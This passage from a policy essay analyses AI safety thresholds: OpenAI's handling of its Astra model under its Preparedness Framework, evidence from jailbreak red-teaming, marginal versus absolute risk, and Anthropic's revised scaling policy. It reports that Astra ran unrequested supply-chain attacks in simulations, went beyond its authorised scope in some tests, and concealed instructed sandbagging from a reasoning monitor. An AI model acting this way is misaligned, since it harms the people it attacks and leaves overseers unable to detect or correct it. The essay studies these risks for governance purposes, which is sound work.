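OpenAI appears not to have updated its Preparedness Framework before Astra reached the Critical level or before releasing the model. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the document and that it needed an approach that extended beyond the current version. When it referred to the framework on 1 September, it linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the April 2025 version. OpenAI released Astra two days later. On 28 September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practice of requiring safety documentation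 for frontier training.

OpenAI may have written a fuller standard for internal use. It says the published account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. The internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient. The April 2025 framework does not require a Critical standard to be public. But anyone who doubts the company's judgement will not be reassured by a standard that only the company can see.

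### The evidence on misuse

OpenAI released the general version of Astra broadly, with full cyber safeguards, but at first let only a small group of testers use its strongest abilities for advanced security work. It planned to widen that access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. The company expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted.

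OpenAI reports tests in which Astra was asked to build proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is usable. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the requests with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access, which is for vetted users. The safety of Daybreak Blue therefore depends mainly on the vetting. The total residual risk is the sum of the residual risks from each group of users, and a single figure for "Astra's safeguards" would hide the difference between them.

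The general version of Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only safeguard in the running example and stopped 91.5 per cent of attempts, the remaining risk would be 4.25 T. But the figure is not an estimate of b, the share of attempts that all the safeguards stop. Astra also has separate filters that scan conversations and block dangerous answers, and staff who can suspend accounts, so b could be higher. It could also be lower, because real attackers will not limit themselves to a fixed set of prompts.

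The red-team results cover more of the system. Four private organisations tested the safeguards with more information than an ordinary customer has, including feedback on which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this kind.

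This is good evidence that breaking Astra's safeguards takes considerable skill and effort, but it does not show how likely someone is to try and succeed. To convert hours of testing into a yearly likelihood, OpenAI would need a calculation like the one Clymer and colleagues propose, with an explicit guess about how many attackers there would be and how long they would keep trying. In its published conclusion, OpenAI states only that the safeguards are sufficient.

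### The evidence on unauthorised actions

For harm that Astra might cause without a malicious user, OpenAI relied mainly on alignment, with monitoring as a second layer. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the target in 56 per cent of tests, whereas OpenAI reports that Astra never did. Astra's true rate could still be above zero, since even 300 clean tests would be consistent with a rate of 1 in 100. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

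A result from the UK AI Security Institute supports that caution. The Next Web reported in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that the institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install), although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its assignment. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

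These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. One possible explanation is that they count completed attacks, so they depend on a model's skill as well as how often it tries. GPT-5.6 Sol might have tried more than 6.3 per cent of the time but sometimes failed. Another is that Astra behaves well in settings that resemble its training and less well elsewhere. Either way, completed attacks matter more to the public because failed attempts do less damage.

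The 29.2 per cent figure measures unmitigated behaviour, not residual risk. If the classifiers stopped, hypothetically, 99 per cent of these attacks, about 3 in every 1,000 such runs would still end in a successful attack. A yearly risk would also depend on how often customers give Astra tasks that could prompt the same behaviour. The test is most useful as a warning about how much depends on the classifiers.

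OpenAI's monitors are a further safeguard, but they may work least well when the model is trying to mislead them. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the affected answers, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could control the content of its reasoning far better than its predecessor, but did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

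Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better in some tests. They caught every attack that OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out on the planted targets, but missed some sabotage in another experiment. Astra hid its behaviour mostly because testers had told it to. Even so, a developer should not multiply the chance of misbehaviour by a monitor's average failure rate. If a model misbehaves in 1 session in 10,000 and a monitor catches 99 per cent of ordinary misbehaviour, the developer might conclude that misbehaviour goes undetected in 1 session in a million. But if the model also hides its reasoning when it misbehaves, and the monitor catches only 11 per cent of such cases, the true figure is 89 in a million.

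### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed inside the company

By contrast, OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In November, the company said the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

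A capability threshold would not have separated the two models, because Astra was already at the top of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale and its successor was presumably at least as capable. The release was stopped because of how the model behaved, which affects the residual risk but not the capability level. This supports the two-step design, because the second step led to a refusal as well as an approval.

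It also shows that the decision depended almost entirely on the second step. OpenAI approved one Critical model and held back the next based on alignment tests for which it had published no pass mark. If it later releases GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders will need the test results and the pass mark to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

### Did the line hold?

On one reading, the Critical threshold worked as intended. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the capability, almost four weeks before it made a formal finding. It delayed a valuable model, stopped part of its own research and accepted a large monitoring bill. It then released Astra with stronger safeguards and restricted access to the most dangerous abilities. A company that did not take its framework seriously would be unlikely to do this at the height of a commercial race. However, the Hugging Face incident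 had also pushed OpenAI towards tighter security, so not every pause can be attributed to the threshold.

On the other reading, OpenAI stopped treating the threshold as binding as soon as a model reached it. The framework called for a halt, but OpenAI continued the parts of the work that met its new controls. The framework was supposed to change before any model became Critical, and apparently it did not. OpenAI published its requirements for Critical safeguards and its verdict that Astra had met them in the same announcement. A developer that sets a standard after seeing the results can, even with honest intentions, choose one that those results meet.

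In OpenAI's defence, the duty to halt may never have applied if read literally, because OpenAI did not formally place Astra at the Critical level until 1 September, and by then it had specified what the safeguards must do. But this reading weakens the rule, because a company could always continue development while it was "unable to rule out" the level and announce the finding once the safeguards were ready. The framework also called for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI merely forecast would become Critical, so precautions were plainly not meant to wait for the formal finding. The rule would be stronger if the halt began when the company could no longer rule the capability out.

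Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different promises. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when a model became dangerous, as it had promised, but it did not, at least publicly, keep its promise to decide beforehand what would count as strong enough. The second promise matters more for an intolerable-risk threshold, which is meant to fix the limit before anyone has a finished model to sell. OpenAI could repair this failure by publishing a standard for the Critical level, with the tests and pass marks for each route to harm, before it has results for the next model.

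## Comparing with a fixed baseline or with what others have released

A developer that publishes its pass marks in advance can still end up with a limit that moves, if it judges each model against whatever other companies have already released. So far, the developer has compared the absolute risk from one release with its tolerance, T. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and models already make possible:

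marginal risk = risk to the public with the release − risk to the public without it.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose somebody has already published the weights of a model that helps attackers exactly as much as the invented one. All 50 attackers can use it, so the public already faces a risk of 50 T. If the developer now publishes the invented model's weights too, the absolute risk of the release is 50 times the tolerance, but its marginal risk is zero.

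### What a release adds

The best argument for the marginal measure is that withholding something people can already get elsewhere prevents very little harm. In the case just described, the attackers would be just as capable if the developer never released its model, and everyone with a legitimate use for the model would lose its benefits.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure for models with open weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, lists its six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk that exists without open models, and identifies the defences that already exist. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against,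 and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

For fraudulent email, the steps can lead to a low estimate. Criminals could write convincing messages before language models existed, and a spam filter or a bank's fraud check works the same way whoever wrote the message. A model that drafts such emails may therefore add little risk. For a biological weapon, the existing risk is lower and the defences are slower, so the same amount of help could add much more.

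Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because the studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. This work does not show that open models are safe, although people sometimes cite it that way. An unmeasured marginal risk may be large, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with such baselines.

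The baseline also has to be what attackers can actually get. A developer would be wrong to argue that its open-weights model adds no risk because a closed model is equally capable, since attackers can use the closed model only through its safeguards. In the running example, the hosted model leaves a risk of 0.5 T and an equally capable open one creates 50 T, so the open release adds about 49.5 T. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore seems too lenient when it reserves the most intensive evaluation for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. An open model slightly behind that frontier could still be the most dangerous one that attackers can use freely.

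### Ten releases at 10 per cent

Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable, but they object to relying on this comparison because many models without sufficient safeguards are already available, and each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. They call this a "slippery slope". Their warning applies most strongly to a developer that compares each open-weights release with its previous one.

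Suppose that existing models create a risk of exactly T, and that each new open release adds 10 per cent to the total. After ten releases the risk is

1.1¹⁰ × T ≈ 2.6 T.

The first release adds 0.1 T and the tenth adds about 0.24 T, so each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. After 25 releases, the total risk is nearly 11 T. With several companies publishing models, this could happen quickly.

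Evaluators might not notice each step. In the invented uplift study, the model raised participants' scores by 12 points. A successor that was 10 per cent more helpful would raise them by 13.2, and a study would need more than 2,000 people in each group for a difference of 1.2 points to be statistically significant. Evaluators running smaller studies would probably find no significant increase over the previous model, ten times in a row. If they compared the tenth successor with the original control group instead, the accumulated difference would be easy to detect.

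Comparing each release only with what is already available leaves out how that release affects later decisions. A developer that adds 10 per cent to the baseline today gives the next developer a higher baseline from which to add another 10. A defender of marginal risk can correctly reply that this slope does not make any single comparison false, and that refusing the eleventh release would not undo the first ten, since nobody can recall published weights. Closed models are different because a company can withdraw them, which lowers the baseline again.

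Developers could limit both the increase in risk from each release and the total increase. If they also rejected any release that took the risk above twice its starting level, the eighth release in this example would fail because it would bring the risk to 2.1 T, even though it raised the risk by no larger a percentage than the first.

### Fixing the baseline at a date

OpenAI limits the total in this way when it decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. To reach its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, a model must give novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools OpenAI describes as "available in 2021", before ChatGPT was released. A new model therefore cannot stay below the threshold merely because last year's models gave similar help.

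OpenAI uses a similar date when it chooses which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with tools such as those of 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI's baseline is how its own researchers worked in 2024. In a footnote to its July 2026 policy, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons.

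A later baseline date makes the test more lenient, because the help that models gave by then no longer counts against new ones. Any fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce over time. An evaluator who wants a control group with the tools of 2021 has to take away both chatbots and search engines that now write answers with AI. Eventually every leading model will exceed the old baseline, and the test will no longer distinguish between them. That matters less for a trigger than for a ranking, since a trigger only has to show that safeguards are needed.

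OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a partly moving one to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. In the second decision, its Safety Advisory Group considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", including models from other companies that have crossed the same thresholds.

### When a rival drops its safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. The company must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it

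- assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is easiest to defend when the rival has published its weights. If attackers already have an equally helpful model with no safeguards, OpenAI's strict filters mostly inconvenience its own customers.

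It is harder to defend when the rival's model is hosted. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 80 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's stop 99 per cent. If each of the 50 attackers tries both models, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 20.8 per cent of attackers get help from at least one model and the risk is 10.4 T. OpenAI could lower its figure to 81 per cent and still be more protective than the rival, but 35.2 per cent of attackers would then get help and the risk would be 17.6 T.

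The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent a change that large. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and "meaningfully" has no numerical definition. Each in a series of small relaxations could seem to meet the requirement, just as each of the ten releases did. The duty to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's stops two companies from undercutting each other forever, but it would still let every company with such a clause settle for safeguards slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer in the industry.

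Public acknowledgement may be the most useful of the conditions, because governments and customers could then respond. It would be even more useful if OpenAI had to announce the change some time before making it.

### Anthropic's changed pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and made part of its promise to pause depend on what its competitors do. Under the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep the risks below acceptable levels. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

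Version 3.0 replaced it with promises for particular situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as necessary, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

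Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. It says that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

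The direct effect of continuing to compete does not support this argument. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts, leaving a risk of 5 T. If Anthropic also releases an equally capable model with safeguards that stop 99 per cent, attackers can still use the rival's model, so the total risk does not fall. If they try both, it rises to about 5.5 T. The case for continuing must therefore rest on indirect benefits, such as better safety research, more influence over legislation and pressure on rivals to copy good practice. These may be large, but nobody has measured them, and the company that claims them also earns revenue by continuing.

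A further problem is that the wording on the company's lead favours going ahead when Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals. The duty to delay does not apply if Anthropic cannot rule out that a competitor is close behind, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. By contrast, a developer that cannot rule out that its model is dangerous usually takes precautions.

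The duty is also limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate or dramatically accelerate research, so a model that was dangerous only because it helped people make weapons would not trigger it. Under version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Later amendments changed this test, and by version 3.4, in July, either the model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress had to accelerate dramatically, with automation as a likely cause. Anthropic specified that progress that was constant or slowing overall would not meet the acceleration test, even if it were much faster than it would have been without AI.

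Other amendments were more cautious. In April 2026, Anthropic added that its promises did not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic called this mostly a clarification. The change prevents a possible misreading but does not restore the earlier commitment.

Anthropic also set conditions for relying on marginal risk. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain the benefits of continuing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that reporting both absolute and marginal risk lets the company signal that the industry's total is too high. These conditions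 are stronger than OpenAI's in one respect, since executives cannot make the decision alone. However, Anthropic defines marginal risk relative to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and the risk from a rival's hosted model is avoidable because the rival could withdraw it. The rival may also be treating the risk from Anthropic's models as unavoidable.

Critics objected to the change itself as well as to the new terms. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The person who led the rewrite answered part of this criticism in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but that it was responsible for giving the impression that it had committed to pausing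 even if others did not. The post also argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. This is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but a weaker defence of the policy, because a promise to pause is most valuable when there is strong pressure not to, and the competition that created this pressure was foreseeable in 2023.

Anthropic did pause nine months later. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped generally releasing new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing "(or required)" to hold a model back. The pause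 shows that a company can act without a binding promise, but outsiders still cannot infer from it what Anthropic would do next time if a competitor were closer behind.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the wider strategy of setting an example from the front. In his view it also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and a company could set the same example from second place. Anthropic may soon be more specific about speed. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports.

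### If open models catch up within months

A developer's safeguards may protect the public only for a while, even if the developer never relaxes them. Once attackers can get equal help from an open-weights model, they no longer need to defeat the closed model's filters.

In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed closed models by roughly four to eight months. That estimate is for general ability, and the gap may be longer or shorter for a particular danger. An open model could be nearly as good as a closed one at programming but have much less knowledge of pathogens, especially if its developer had filtered the training data. In cybersecurity the gap may sometimes be very small, as Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 suggest.

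In the running example, safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attempts prevent a risk of 49.5 T a year. If an equally dangerous open model appears after four months, they will have prevented as much risk as the tolerance would allow in 16.5 years. If it appears after eight months, they will have prevented 33 years' worth. So the safeguards are well worth having, although the public faces the full 50 T a year once the open model appears.

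Safeguards on closed models can also have a lasting effect if those models stay ahead of open ones. Suppose that the help available from the best models doubles every year, that closed models are perfectly protected, and that attackers always use the best open model. If open models lag four months behind, the risk at any moment is 21 per cent lower than it would be if closed models had no safeguards. If they lag eight months behind, it is 37 per cent lower. If the help grew tenfold every year, the same gaps would lower the risk by 54 and 78 per cent. Faster progress therefore makes the safeguards more valuable, as long as the gap does not shrink.

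The delay is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. Governments could stockpile treatments, and software companies could fix the flaws a closed model has found before an open model finds them. In August 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A developer could help by telling defenders which dangerous abilities its closed model has and when it expects open models to have them.

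The gap also limits what one company's threshold can achieve. A developer can keep its own promise while another company's open release raises the risk to the public far above the tolerated level. Only a limit that also covers the open release, and applies before publication, could prevent that.
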